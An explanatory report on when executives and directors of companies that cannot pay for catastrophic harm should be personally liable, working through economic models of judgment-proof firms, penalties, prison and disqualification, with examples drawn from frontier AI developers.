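# Personal liability of executives and directors when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

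## Why a company's assets limit deterrence, and how individuals can be made to pay

Personal liability of executives and directors means that the people who run a company must answer, with their own money or freedom, for harm the company does or for duties they neglect in running it. Such liability is the exception. Ordinarily, someone injured by a company sues the company, and the company pays. This works well enough while the company has the money, but it works badly when a company can cause far more harm than it could ever pay for. Lawyers and economists have long debated whether the law should then hold liable the individuals who made the company's decisions.

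### The ceiling on what a company can lose

A company is a legal person with its own property and debts. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, stockholders do not have to pay the corporation's debts unless its charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Because of this rule, called limited liability, someone who paid $1,000 for shares can lose only that $1,000, and the victims of an accident can collect only what the company owns.

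Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs an operation that might cause $100 billion of harm. A disaster of either $10 billion or $100 billion would wipe the company out, so the two are equally bad for the owners and for managers who act on their behalf. In the larger disaster, the other $90 billion of harm falls on the victims or on whoever comes to their rescue. Liability that stops having effect above a ceiling in this way is called truncated liability. A party who cannot pay the full damages it owes is called judgment-proof. Some writers keep that word for people with no assets at all, but this report uses the wider meaning, which comes from the economist Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

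In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of the care a party takes, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral party that is strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was careless, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead if its assets *y* are smaller than *L*. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough it takes none.

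Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure costs $200 million and halves the chance of the $100 billion disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But the company has only $10 billion to lose, so the measure would save it only $50 million in expected losses, and it will not buy it. The purchase would make financial sense for the company only if it had about $40 billion or more in assets.

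A negligence rule, which makes a party liable only if it failed to take due care, reduces the problem. If the courts count the measure as due care, buying it removes the company's liability instead of halving the chance of it, so the purchase is worthwhile for a company with about $20 billion or more. This matches Shavell's general result that, under negligence, parties start to take proper care while their assets are still below the harm they might do. The $10 billion company would not buy the measure under either rule.

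Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof company may take up an activity that it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such companies will not necessarily buy enough insurance to cover the harm they could cause. If the $10 billion company bought full cover for a $100 billion loss, nine-tenths of the premium would go towards damages it would otherwise never have paid.

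However, a bankrupting judgment would have taken the money a company spends on safety anyway, so a company that faces such a judgment in effect gets safety at a discount. Trout (2025) takes up this point from the economist T. Randolph Beard in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and adds, following Shavell, that the discount matters less for rarer accidents. In the example above, it is about $1 million on a $200 million measure.

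The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman collected signs that companies do behave like this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Tobacco and hazardous-waste firms had moved dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins had also found that small firms formed unusually fast in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. This last finding is more suggestive than conclusive, because Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and inferred the motive from the pattern. Later work is firmer. Trout describes the evidence from environmental liability as strong, including a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower, and cites the same study for the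 finding that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

Even a very large company can be unable to pay for the harm it causes, because the possible harm can exceed its assets. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single AI developer could cover damages on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout considered a much lower figure, $20 billion, which is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many of the AI startups could not.

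The conclusion about the startups is based on their finances in 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at around $60 billion. A company that grows fast enough can outgrow a $20 billion test, but a loss on the scale of the pandemic would be 800 times that amount. Market value also overstates what victims could collect because, as Trout points out, much of a young AI company's worth lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff. In a bankruptcy, such assets sell for little, and staff can leave.

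Once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil makes this point about AI developers.

### Owners, directors and officers

Shavell lists many possible remedies, including direct safety regulation and requirements that companies carry insurance or hold a minimum of assets before they begin. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the last two can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. The remedy most relevant here is extending liability to people connected with the injurer. According to Shavell's 1986 paper, this reduces risk to the degree that those people have assets of their own at stake and can control what the injurer does.

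The second condition distinguishes between a company's shareholders, directors and officers. Shareholders own the company. Directors sit on its board, which under the Delaware Code manages the company's business or directs those who do. The board usually appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the company from day to day. An ordinary shareholder in a public company can lose money but has almost no say in whether the company buys the $200 million safety measure, while the chief executive has a great deal of say. One person can be all three, as many founders are, and courts then consider in which capacity that person acted.

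This report is about the people who make a company's decisions, whether or not they own shares, but much of the academic debate has been about owners. Hansmann and Kraakman would make each shareholder pay a proportionate part of the damages that the company cannot pay, and they considered wider liability for directors and officers an inferior substitute. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would instead hold liable whoever actually controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, including controllers who hold no shares. *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (2004) proposes vicarious liability for high-ranking officers, which would make them liable for the company's wrongs without proof that they did anything wrong themselves.

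Making individuals liable still leaves a limit on how much can be recovered. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that unlimited shareholder liability only moves that limit to the point of personal bankruptcy. Managers would reach that point quickly. A chief executive with a fortune of $100 million could cover only a tenth of one percent of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. Personal liability is therefore close to useless for compensating the victims of a catastrophe. Any case for it has to be that the prospect of losing one's own fortune or freedom changes decisions that the prospect of the company's ruin does not. Economists have tried to capture this claim in formal models.

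### Four routes to a person

The oldest route is a tort claim, a civil suit for a wrong that injures someone. Victims can bring one only after harm has occurred, and they receive the damages. Limited liability does not protect a manager from such a suit, because it concerns the manager's own wrong rather than the company's debt. The Pennsylvania decision in *Loeffler v. McShane* repeats the usual American rule that an officer who takes part in the company's tort is personally liable for it, but that holding the title is not enough. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, considers these claims mainly useful when a company has too little money to compensate its victims, since well-funded companies invariably protect their managers from having to pay.

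Directors and officers also owe duties to the company itself. If they breach those duties, the company can sue them, or shareholders can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin, & Jenrette, Inc* (2004), whether a claim belongs to the company or to the shareholders personally depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. A Delaware court applied this test in *In re Syncor International Corporation Shareholders Litigation* and dismissed the shareholders' own claim because the duty was owed to Syncor, which had suffered the damage and would receive any recovery.

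A claim for damages of this kind normally requires harm to the company. A town destroyed by an explosion has no such claim, however badly the board behaved, and it receives part of the recovery only if the company is insolvent and the money goes into the pool for creditors. The ceiling also applies here, because shareholders of the $10 billion company can lose only $10 billion. A manager who faithfully serves their interests therefore has the same reason as before to disregard the remaining $90 billion.

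A civil penalty is a sum that a person or company must pay for breaking a rule in a statute. A regulator or a government lawyer brings the case, and usually does not have to prove that the violation caused harm. The money normally goes to the public treasury, though some statutes allow the agency to pass it on to victims. A manager can be made to pay a civil penalty only if the legislature wrote the rule to cover individuals as well as companies.

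The last route is criminal conviction. A public prosecutor brings the charge, any fine goes to the state, and the court may also order the offender to repay victims. Some offences, such as manslaughter, require harm, but many do not. Making a false statement to a safety inspector, for example, is a crime whether or not harm follows. Prison is the only sanction that does not depend on what the offender owns. Shavell saw it as a way to influence people for whom losing their assets is too small a threat, but warned that criminal sanctions are costly for society to impose. Kraakman reports a similar argument from Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky that, when the possible harm is very large, a company may be unable to punish its employees severely enough, so state fines and imprisonment may have a place.

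Whether a way of holding someone liable requires harm matters little for ordinary accidents, which are frequent and leave the courts working. It matters much more for catastrophes because, as Weil points out, some could leave no working legal system in which to sue. A penalty or prosecution can follow a skipped test or a falsified report years before anything goes wrong. But the people who write the rules must do so in advance, and they may not know which precaution will turn out to matter.

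Three arrangements can keep these routes from reaching a manager's own money. Exculpation is a clause in the company's charter that removes personal damages for careless, though not disloyal, conduct. Most public companies have one, according to the open casebook H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024). Indemnification is the company's payment of a director's or officer's legal costs, settlements or damages. The Delaware Code permits it, within limits, for people who acted in good faith. Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance, which the company usually buys, pays such costs. Delaware law allows it to cover even liabilities that the company could not itself indemnify.

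The dispute over personal liability therefore comes down to whether the law covers the decision, whether the individual bears the cost, and whether that changes how the individual acts. A board that approves a lawful and well-documented gamble that could cost other people $100 billion may have taken part in no tort, breached no duty and broken no statute. A director whose company or insurer pays the whole settlement loses time and perhaps reputation, but no money. A chief executive who faces personal ruin might buy the $200 million safety measure, or might leave the post to someone with less to lose.

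## The case for holding decision-makers liable

Employers are usually held liable for their employees' wrongs because the employer has more money. A delivery driver who causes a serious crash cannot pay for it, so the victim sues the delivery company. Kraakman argued in 1984, and again in the 1998 survey, that this reasoning can also apply in reverse, with managers' personal liability serving as a backstop when the company has too little money.

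A manager's savings would cover almost none of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. What Kraakman calls the gatekeeper strategy is more relevant in such cases. Lawmakers forbid companies to reimburse managers for their own misconduct, or extend liability to others, including accountants and outside directors (board members who don't work for the company). This is meant to add to a threat against the company that may be too weak by itself. A gatekeeper can refuse to approve or assist a dangerous project, but this achieves little if the company can easily find a more compliant replacement.

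### The deterrence trap

Fines can fail to deter a company that cannot pay them, a problem that Coffee (1981) called the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. A fine deters a calculating offender only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the offence. In Coffee's example, a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million, which the company does not have, so threatening a still larger fine would add no deterrence. An individual's wealth is limited too, but a court can send an individual to prison.

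In this example, poor detection causes the trap, not the size of the harm. Coffee thought safety and environmental offences were especially hard to detect because their victims often never learn what injured them. A catastrophe is harder to hide than these offences, but the decision that led to it may be just as easy to hide.

Managers also have interests of their own. Coffee describes a middle manager whose division is about to miss its profit target. Breaking the law carries a 40 percent risk of getting caught, which is too high for the company, but a manager who obeys it faces a 50 percent risk of dismissal. A heavier fine on the company affects this manager only indirectly. *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives* (Garoupa, 2000) cites evidence from Alexander and Cohen that managers who commit corporate crimes are generally not serving their shareholders.

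According to Coffee, most corporate crime happens in lower and middle management, because senior executives set the profit targets and leave the methods to others. This is an objection to concentrating liability at the top, but it applies more to a falsified emissions test than to a decision on whether to spend $200 million on safety, which few companies would leave to a plant manager.

Coffee wanted prosecutors to charge the company as well as its staff. The same evidence can often be used against both, and charging both gives each defendant a reason to implicate the others in return for a lighter sentence.

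### What an employer cannot do to an employee

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state has a role in punishing employees even when the company faces damages, because the company's own sanctions are too mild. Dismissal hurts an employee only to the extent that the next job is worse, and a lawsuit recovers only the assets that the company can find. The state can usually extract more, because someone who faces jail for not paying a criminal fine will use up savings and borrow from relatives.

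In their numerical example, an employee can take care at a personal cost of $2,000, which cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 percent to 1 percent and so prevents $15,000 of expected harm. The company pays for every accident but cannot see whether the employee took care, and after an accident it can at most withhold the year's pay. For the job to be worth taking, an employee who takes care must end up with $30,000 on average, which requires a wage of about $32,300. At that wage, an employee who takes no care ends up with about $31,000 on average, so the employee does not take care.

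Polinsky and Shavell then suppose that the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The employee now takes care, because carelessness leaves them with $28,000 on average and care with $30,000. The company has to raise wages to cover the risk of the fine, but it still gains because it pays for fewer accidents. Its cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $37,000 if the state deducts the employee's $100,000 from what the company owes for the accident. Without that deduction, the cost is $38,000, and customers pay for more harm than the company causes.

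Larger damages against the company would generally not have the same effect. A company that pays for the full harm already presses its staff as hard as it can, so Polinsky and Shavell expect punitive damages mostly to raise prices. The employee's lack of money matters more as the harm grows. In another of their examples, where the harm is $1 million, an employee would take proper care only if the company could seize $939,000 of the employee's assets. Few people have that much, and no employee of Exxon or Union Carbide had assets close to the harm from the *Exxon Valdez* spill or the chemical disaster at Bhopal.

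Polinsky and Shavell would keep the company strictly liable and punish the employee only for negligence. An employee who takes due care then avoids the penalty, as a company does under a negligence rule, so a penalty of limited size can induce more care than it would under strict liability. The company stays strictly liable so that its prices reflect the cost of accidents that happen even when everyone is careful.

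All of this assumes that the company can pay in full. Under that assumption, Polinsky and Shavell's company welcomes fines on its staff because it wants more care than it can enforce. That conclusion fails for the $10 billion company from the earlier example, which cannot pay in full. It does not want its managers to buy the $200 million safety measure, because the purchase would leave it $150 million worse off on average. A personal penalty is therefore more necessary, but the company now has a motive to help its managers escape it.

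Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, asked when it matters whether the state fines the company or the individual. In their model, a risk manager chooses how much care to take and the company chooses how much to produce. The chance of an accident is constant, but the damage it does depends on both choices. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average result, and the state detects and fines every accident at no cost.

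If pay is flexible enough, it makes no difference whether the state fines the company or the manager. A company that expects a fine can cut the pay of a careless manager, and a manager who expects a fine can demand more pay from a company whose scale of production raises the damage. This holds only if the company can observe the manager's care, pay responds to the choices of both sides, fines are set at the right level, and both parties can afford them.

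Segerson and Tietenberg thought environmental cases fail each of these conditions to some degree. For example, damage may come to light after the manager has left, or nobody may be able to trace it to one person. If pay cannot reflect the manager's care but can still reflect the company's choices, fining the manager works but fining only the company does not. If pay reflects neither, the state has to fine both. If the parties do not have enough money, no combination of fines works, and Segerson and Tietenberg turn to prison sentences.

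### How large the personal threat must be

This original illustration uses the earlier example to estimate how much a manager would have to stand to lose. The safety measure costs *C* ($200 million) and cuts the chance of a disaster by *d* (0.5 percentage points), and the company has assets of *A* ($10 billion). The manager who makes the decision bears a fraction *s* of the company's gains and losses, through shares or bonuses. If the disaster happens, the manager also personally loses *W* with probability *q*, the chance that someone enforces the penalty.

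Buying the measure costs the manager *sC*. It saves *dsA* in expected losses on the manager's stake in the company and *dqW* in expected penalties. The manager therefore buys it if

*W* ≥ *s*(*C*/*d* − *A*)/*q*

Here *C*/*d* is $40 billion, so the bracket comes to $30 billion. A salaried manager whose bonus gives a 0.01 percent share would pay $20,000 for the measure and save $5,000 in expected losses, so the expected penalty has to make up the remaining $15,000. If enforcement is certain, *W* has to be $3 million. A founder with a 1 percent share would pay $2 million to save $500,000, so *W* has to be $300 million. If only one disaster in ten leads to a penalty, *W* rises to $30 million for the manager and $3 billion for the founder.

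The salaried manager is easier to deter because skipping the safety measure brings so little personal gain. The penalty only has to outweigh that gain, so it can be a tiny fraction of the harm. A manager who receives one ten-thousandth of the company's savings needs to bear only one ten-thousandth of the $90 billion that the company would leave unpaid, or $9 million. If losing that amount were certain after a disaster, the manager would buy every safety measure that is worth its cost to society. A manager's personal wealth may therefore be large enough for deterrence even when it is far too small to compensate the victims.

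Founders are also harder to deter because their shares in the company can't be used to pay a penalty. Someone who owns 1 percent of the $10 billion company has $100 million in shares, but the disaster wipes out those shares whether or not a court imposes a penalty, and the formula already counts that loss. The $300 million has to come from other wealth. A founder worth $120 million, with $100 million of it in the company, has only $20 million left for a court to take. The effect of proposals aimed at the founders of AI companies therefore depends on how much those founders own outside their companies.

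The figures assume a risk-neutral manager. A smaller penalty would deter a more cautious one, though the same caution could lead the manager to reject worthwhile projects. Ambition raises the necessary penalty. If skipping the measure lets the salaried manager meet a profit target and collect a $500,000 bonus, the penalty must rise from $3 million to $103 million, even if enforcement is certain. Coffee described this pressure, which a shareholding of 0.01 percent does not capture.

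The company could also pay the manager for running the risk, openly or through such bonuses. If the penalty is $100 million, payable only after a disaster, skipping the measure adds $500,000 to the manager's expected loss. A company that gains $150 million from skipping it can easily cover that. In Garoupa's model, if owners can see what their managers do and bargain with them freely, it makes little difference which of them the state punishes, and only the total penalty matters. The manager and the owners in the illustration would then decide as one party with a 100 percent share, and *W* would have to be $30 billion. The case for personal liability is strongest where companies cannot or dare not make such bargains.

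Garoupa finds that punishing managers has a further advantage when owners cannot tell whether profit came from honest work or from harmful conduct. Owners who fear a fine on the company give managers a smaller share of the profit, which reduces the harmful conduct but also weakens the managers' reason to work hard. A penalty on the managers alone avoids this side effect, but if they cannot pay all of it, the best policy is to fine the company for some of the remainder and tolerate some harm that nobody pays for.

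### Prison and disqualification

Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison is justified when the largest fine a person can pay still produces too little care and the burden of imprisonment on society is small enough. If that burden includes the prisoner's suffering, the best sentence after an accident may be no prison at all. This applies to a rule that imprisons people whether or not they were careful. Under a negligence rule, the threat of prison can induce care without anyone going to prison, as long as the courts make no mistakes.

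Segerson and Tietenberg reach a similar result. They first consider a sentence that follows every accident and grows with the damage. Each accident then costs society both the damage and the imprisonment, while the manager feels only the imprisonment, so the manager still takes too little care unless a conviction also does great harm to the manager's reputation. A sentence only for managers who fell short of due care does not have this defect. It works if

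*J* ≥ *B*/[*p*(1 + *φ*)]

where *J* is the burden of the sentence expressed in money, *B* is what the manager gains by being careless, *p* is the chance of an accident, and *φ* is the loss of reputation as a proportion of *J*. The amount of damage does not appear in the condition.

For the salaried manager in the illustration, *B* is $15,000, and the chance of a disaster without the measure is 1 percent. Leaving reputation aside, the sentence has to be as bad as losing $1.5 million. This is half the earlier $3 million because here buying the measure removes the threat of punishment entirely, instead of just halving the chance of a disaster that would trigger it. If the damage the conviction does to the manager's reputation is as bad as the sentence, a sentence as bad as losing $750,000 is enough.

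Many people with modest savings would probably find even a short prison term worse than losing $1.5 million. Whether the founder would find any sentence worse than losing $150 million depends on the person. But a founder can still lose their freedom after the company's shares become worthless. Companies would also find it harder to pay managers to accept the risk of prison, since a board that paid a manager to commit a crime would itself risk prosecution.

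Prison does not solve the problem of weak enforcement. If the chance of conviction is only 10 percent, the penalty needed to deter a crime is ten times what it would be if conviction were certain, and no sentence can take more than the rest of a person's life. Coffee noted that many corporate crimes require proof that the offender acted knowingly or wilfully, which is difficult in cases about safety rules. A criminal offence of negligence does not require that proof. Segerson and Tietenberg cited the US Clean Water Act, under which a first negligent violation could at the time bring a fine of up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison.

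Disqualification is an order that bars someone from running a company. Polinsky and Shavell do not discuss it, but the case for it follows from their explanation of why dismissal is a weak threat. A dismissed executive can take a similar job elsewhere, but a ban closes off those jobs. If senior posts pay someone $1 million a year more than other work, a ten-year ban costs that person up to $10 million. A court might never collect this money through a fine, because the person has not yet earned it.

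A ban also costs the state much less than a prison place, and it removes from office someone who has already neglected a safety duty. A ban means little to an executive who is about to retire, but a founder who doesn't need the income may still care a great deal about losing control of the company.

### Penalties for a breach before any harm

The penalties in the illustration so far apply only after a disaster, but penalties can also apply earlier. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement partly by when the authorities act. A legislature can require the $200 million safety measure and punish a manager who skips it, whether or not anything goes wrong.

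Garoupa and Obidzinski find in *The Scope of Punishment* that, in a simple model with risk-neutral offenders, penalties for the act and penalties for the harm deter equally well, although penalties for the act fall on more people. This no longer holds when offenders have limited assets, because a penalty for harm is imposed less often and so must be very large, and the offender may be unable to pay it.

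The table gives the smallest penalty that would make each manager in the illustration buy the safety measure if the chance of enforcement is 10 percent. For the first two rules, that is the chance of a penalty once a disaster has happened. For the last, it is the chance that an inspector discovers the omission.

| When the manager faces the penalty | Salaried manager (0.01% share) | Founder (1% share) |
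|---|---|---|
| After any disaster | $30 million | $3 billion |
| After a disaster, if the manager skipped the measure | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| For skipping the measure, with or without a disaster | $150,000 | $15 million |

The penalty for skipping the measure is 100 to 200 times smaller than the others because it does not depend on an event that will probably never happen. Many salaried executives could pay $150,000. A fine at the Clean Water Act's old maximum of $25,000 a day would reach that amount in six days and the founder's $15 million in 600 days.

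The timing also lets the founder pay the $15 million by selling some shares. A 1 percent stake in the company is worth about $100 million before a disaster and nothing afterward.

A penalty for the breach itself can also work where a catastrophe would leave no court to act. If a penalty applies only after such a disaster, the chance *q* that it is imposed is zero, however severe it is. The chance that an inspector finds a skipped safety test this year does not depend on whether courts would survive a disaster.

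This approach requires somebody to define the duty and check compliance before any damage occurs. Segerson and Tietenberg's condition for prison also depends on the authorities knowing what due care is and recognising a failure to take it. Under a general duty to take reasonable precautions, the regulator does not have to choose the right measure in advance, but a breach is harder to prove when nothing has yet gone wrong. A duty to report test results truthfully avoids part of the difficulty, because a prosecutor can prove that someone falsified a result without knowing whether that test would have prevented a disaster.

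## The case for keeping liability on the company

Critics of personal liability would rather hold the company liable and leave it to control its own managers. They most often argue that managers who could lose everything they own will avoid risks worth taking.

### Managers who bear the losses but not the gains

*Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law* (Wagner, 2015) describes a legal system that seems to encourage managers to be too cautious. On paper, German managers are liable to the company for ordinary carelessness, must prove that a disputed decision was careful, and face damages with no upper limit. The profits from their good decisions go to the company, apart from any bonus they receive.

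In Wagner's example, a manager chooses between two projects. The first has a 70 percent chance of gaining 30 and a 30 percent chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 15. The second has a 90 percent chance of gaining 90 and a 10 percent chance of losing 150, for an average gain of 66. The company would want the second. But a manager who pays for losses and receives none of the gains chooses the first, because the average loss he would have to pay is 6 for the first project and 15 for the second.

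Investors can share the risk of a company's losses more sensibly than its managers can. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, point out that creditors accept a lower return because shareholders lose their money first, while shareholders take that larger risk in exchange for the gains if the company does well. A manager who must pay for the company's losses has the shareholders' risk without their gains. Shareholders can also spread their money over many companies, but a manager usually has only one job. Able people may therefore refuse the post or demand more pay for it. Wagner concludes that damages paid by managers cannot really compensate a company, because it pays them back through higher salaries, and that their only useful purpose is deterrence.

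Managers can be deterred by having to pay only part of the loss. If Wagner's manager bears 10 percent of both gains and losses, the first project is worth 1.5 to the manager and the second 6.6, so the manager chooses the second. Wagner would approximate this arrangement by capping a manager's liability at three years' bonuses or half of total pay over those years, whichever is more, and banning insurance against that liability.

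Spamann (2015), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, argues that if lawsuits cost nothing, some personal liability would always improve on performance pay alone. Companies already tie managers' pay to the share price, but the share price depends on many things besides managers' decisions. Courts make mistakes too, but by the informativeness principle in economics, combining a court's view of a decision with the share price gives better evidence of a manager's conduct than the share price alone.

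Spamann imagines a director who holds 0.1 percent of the company's stock. The company replaces the stock with cash, options that pay 0.1 percent of any rise in the company's value, and damages of 0.1 percent of any fall that a court blames on the board. If the court blamed the board for every fall, the director would be in the same position as before. If the court sometimes clears a board that was unlucky, the company can raise the damages to 0.105 percent, cut the options to 0.09 percent and make up the difference in cash. This leaves the director just as well off and with the same incentives, but it costs the shareholders less, because a cautious person prefers certain cash to a risky option of the same average value.

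Many lawyers fear that courts will blame managers for reasonable risks that turned out badly. Spamann replies that the rules can correct for this bias, for example by penalising only excessive caution. Liability can also be small, perhaps 1 percent of the loss for a chief executive and 0.1 percent for a director. *Why Agents need Discretion* (Engert and Goldlücke, 2016) finds that leniency towards managers can be the best policy, but it assumes that a liable manager owes the full loss, up to everything the manager owns. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the law can limit how much a manager owes.

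Spamann's own objection is the cost of litigation. A lawsuit over the pay of a former Disney president led to a 37-day trial, and legal costs in such cases can exceed $10 million. If a week of the chief executive's attention adds 0.1 percent to a company's value, a week of giving evidence costs a $10 billion company another $10 million. Courts also find business strategy hard to judge, and share-based pay already gives managers of public companies fairly good incentives. Spamann thinks liability would probably improve those incentives too little to justify the expense in ordinary cases.

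The discussion so far concerns managers' liability to the company, which Leyens and Faure (2017) distinguish from liability to outsiders such as creditors. Liability to the company protects owners from their managers, whereas the case for liability to outsiders starts from the owners' limited liability.

Managers who share gains and losses in equal proportion choose as a sole owner would. Their choices are also best for society only if the company bears all the losses. Wagner treats the two as the same, but the $10 billion company from the earlier example would not bear all the losses from a catastrophe.

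Spamann recognises this exception. When a company harms outsiders and limited liability protects its owners, the share price does not reflect the full harm, which may explain why some executives are liable for environmental damage. The cost of litigation also matters less here. On Spamann's figures, a lawsuit that takes up a week of the chief executive's time would cost about $20 million, while the safety measure in the example would cost $200 million and prevent $500 million of expected harm.

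Personal liability can still make managers too cautious, and an original calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the company is considering a project with a 1 percent chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, and would pay any profit to its owners before anything went wrong. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the project is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. A risk-neutral manager who owns 0.01 percent of the company would receive $100,000 from a $1 billion profit, but would have a 1 percent chance of losing a $1 million stake. If the manager is also sure to face a $9 million penalty after a disaster, the total expected loss is $100,000, so the manager accepts only projects that earn more than the $1 billion expected harm. If the penalty is $100 million, the manager rejects any project that earns less than $10.1 billion.

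A penalty that is too large can therefore prevent much worthwhile activity, and for a manager who dislikes risk even $9 million would be too much. This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but not against a limited penalty. A harder problem is that courts may be unable to tell a reckless gamble from a reasonable one. Spamann warns that the best level of liability may then be zero, and gives excessive risk-taking by bank managers as a possible example.

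### Bargains between the company and its managers

Another objection is that, in the models of Garoupa and of Segerson and Tietenberg, it makes little difference whether the company or the manager is liable if both can pay and can bargain freely. Suppose a company risks causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the company is liable, it buys the precaution because doing so reduces its expected damages from $10 million to $5 million.

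If the manager is liable instead and is rich enough to pay, the manager demands $10 million in extra pay to work without the precaution, or $5 million to work with it. The company again buys the precaution, because $5 million plus the $2 million cost is less than $10 million. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, note that companies have to cover their employees' expected liability for accidents, through higher wages or by reimbursing them afterwards.

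The argument fails when the company cannot pay for the harm. In the $100 billion disaster, the company loses its $10 billion whether or not the manager is liable. If the manager is also liable and has $100 million, together they stand to lose $10.1 billion. Who is liable matters in this case because making the manager liable puts more money at risk.

But personal liability may not matter much. If the company and the manager bargain as one party, the measure costs them $200 million and reduces their combined expected losses by only $50.5 million. They therefore still do without it, and the company pays the manager for the extra risk.

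Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company liable for the full harm from its employees' deliberate wrongs gains nothing from those wrongs, so it does not compensate employees for the risk of being punished for them. This argument also holds only if the company can pay for the harm. The $10 billion company gains if its manager skips the measure, so it has a reason to compensate the manager for the risk of punishment, even if skipping the measure is a crime.

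However, bankruptcy also makes the bargain harder to carry out, because a company ruined by a disaster cannot keep a promise to reimburse its managers. The company has to pay them beforehand or buy insurance from an insurer that will still be able to pay, and a manager who fears personal ruin would ask for much more than the average loss.

### Finding the person responsible

Large companies divide decisions among many people, which makes it hard to prove that any one of them is to blame. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, gives the example of a junior manager who bribes foreign officials. Prosecutors are unlikely to convict senior managers who may have suspected the bribery but never authorised or encouraged it, so senior managers have a reason not to find out.

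Companies may also give prosecutors a convenient person to blame. According to Coffee, Boeing got a deferred prosecution agreement by offering up its former chief test pilot as the person who had misled the aviation regulator over the 737 Max. Under such an agreement, prosecutors postpone charges and drop them if the company keeps to agreed terms. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2022. Prosecutors often depend on companies to identify who was responsible, because an internal investigation of a large company can cost $10 million to $30 million, more than most federal prosecutors' offices can afford.

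Arlen and Kraakman argue for holding companies liable because employees often have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, and the company may be able to catch them more cheaply than the state can. A company that has to pay for its employees' wrongs has a reason to make those wrongs harder to commit, to monitor its staff, and to report and punish offenders. Its liability also makes its threats to do so more believable.

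A rule that simply makes the company pay for every offence can discourage it from looking for wrongdoing, because it would have to pay for any offences it might uncover. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a high penalty with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that on average it pays for the harm it causes.

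Actual penalties are much smaller than deterrence requires. Coffee cites Brandon Garrett's finding that fines on public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of their market value. The bank Standard Chartered gained about $7 billion from illegal transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million in fines. If the chance of detection had been 25 percent, deterrence would have required a penalty of $28 billion, which would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank. Judges avoid penalties that might close plants or eliminate jobs, so in practice a company's liability can stop rising well before it reaches the value of the company's assets.

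Insolvency further weakens a company's incentive to police itself. Like the safety measure, better monitoring is worth far less to a company that cannot pay for a disaster than to society. The board has little reason to dismiss a manager who saved the company money by skipping the safety measure. Leniency for reporting an offence may be worthless too, since a company that faces a $40 billion penalty is bankrupt even if a court halves the penalty.

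Defenders of company liability make the good point that the government can fine a company for skipping a safety measure without waiting for harm to occur. Suppose a $10 billion company gains $150 million on average by skipping the measure. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching it, a $1.5 billion fine removes that gain, and the company can afford to pay. When lawmakers can specify the precaution in advance, the company's limited assets do not by themselves prove that individuals must be liable.

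But $1.5 billion is 15 percent of this company's value, and a court may be unwilling to impose that for a skipped test that has harmed nobody. At the same detection rate, a $150,000 fine on the salaried manager would be enough, provided the company did not compensate the manager for it. Courts might find the smaller fine easier to accept.

Coffee has long proposed the equity fine to make large corporate penalties less damaging. The company would issue new shares to a fund for victims instead of paying cash. Existing shareholders would own a smaller share, but the company would keep the money it needs to pay workers and creditors. This could make a $1.5 billion fine more practical before a disaster, but the new shares would be worthless after a disaster that wipes out the company.

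Another of Coffee's proposals would let courts restrict bonuses and stock awards for all senior managers while a convicted company is on probation. Prosecutors would not have to show which managers knew about the crime. This proposal also requires the company to survive. Coffee would keep liability on the company partly to reach individuals, and would make leniency for the company depend on its identifying a senior official who was involved.

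### AI and the fault of managers

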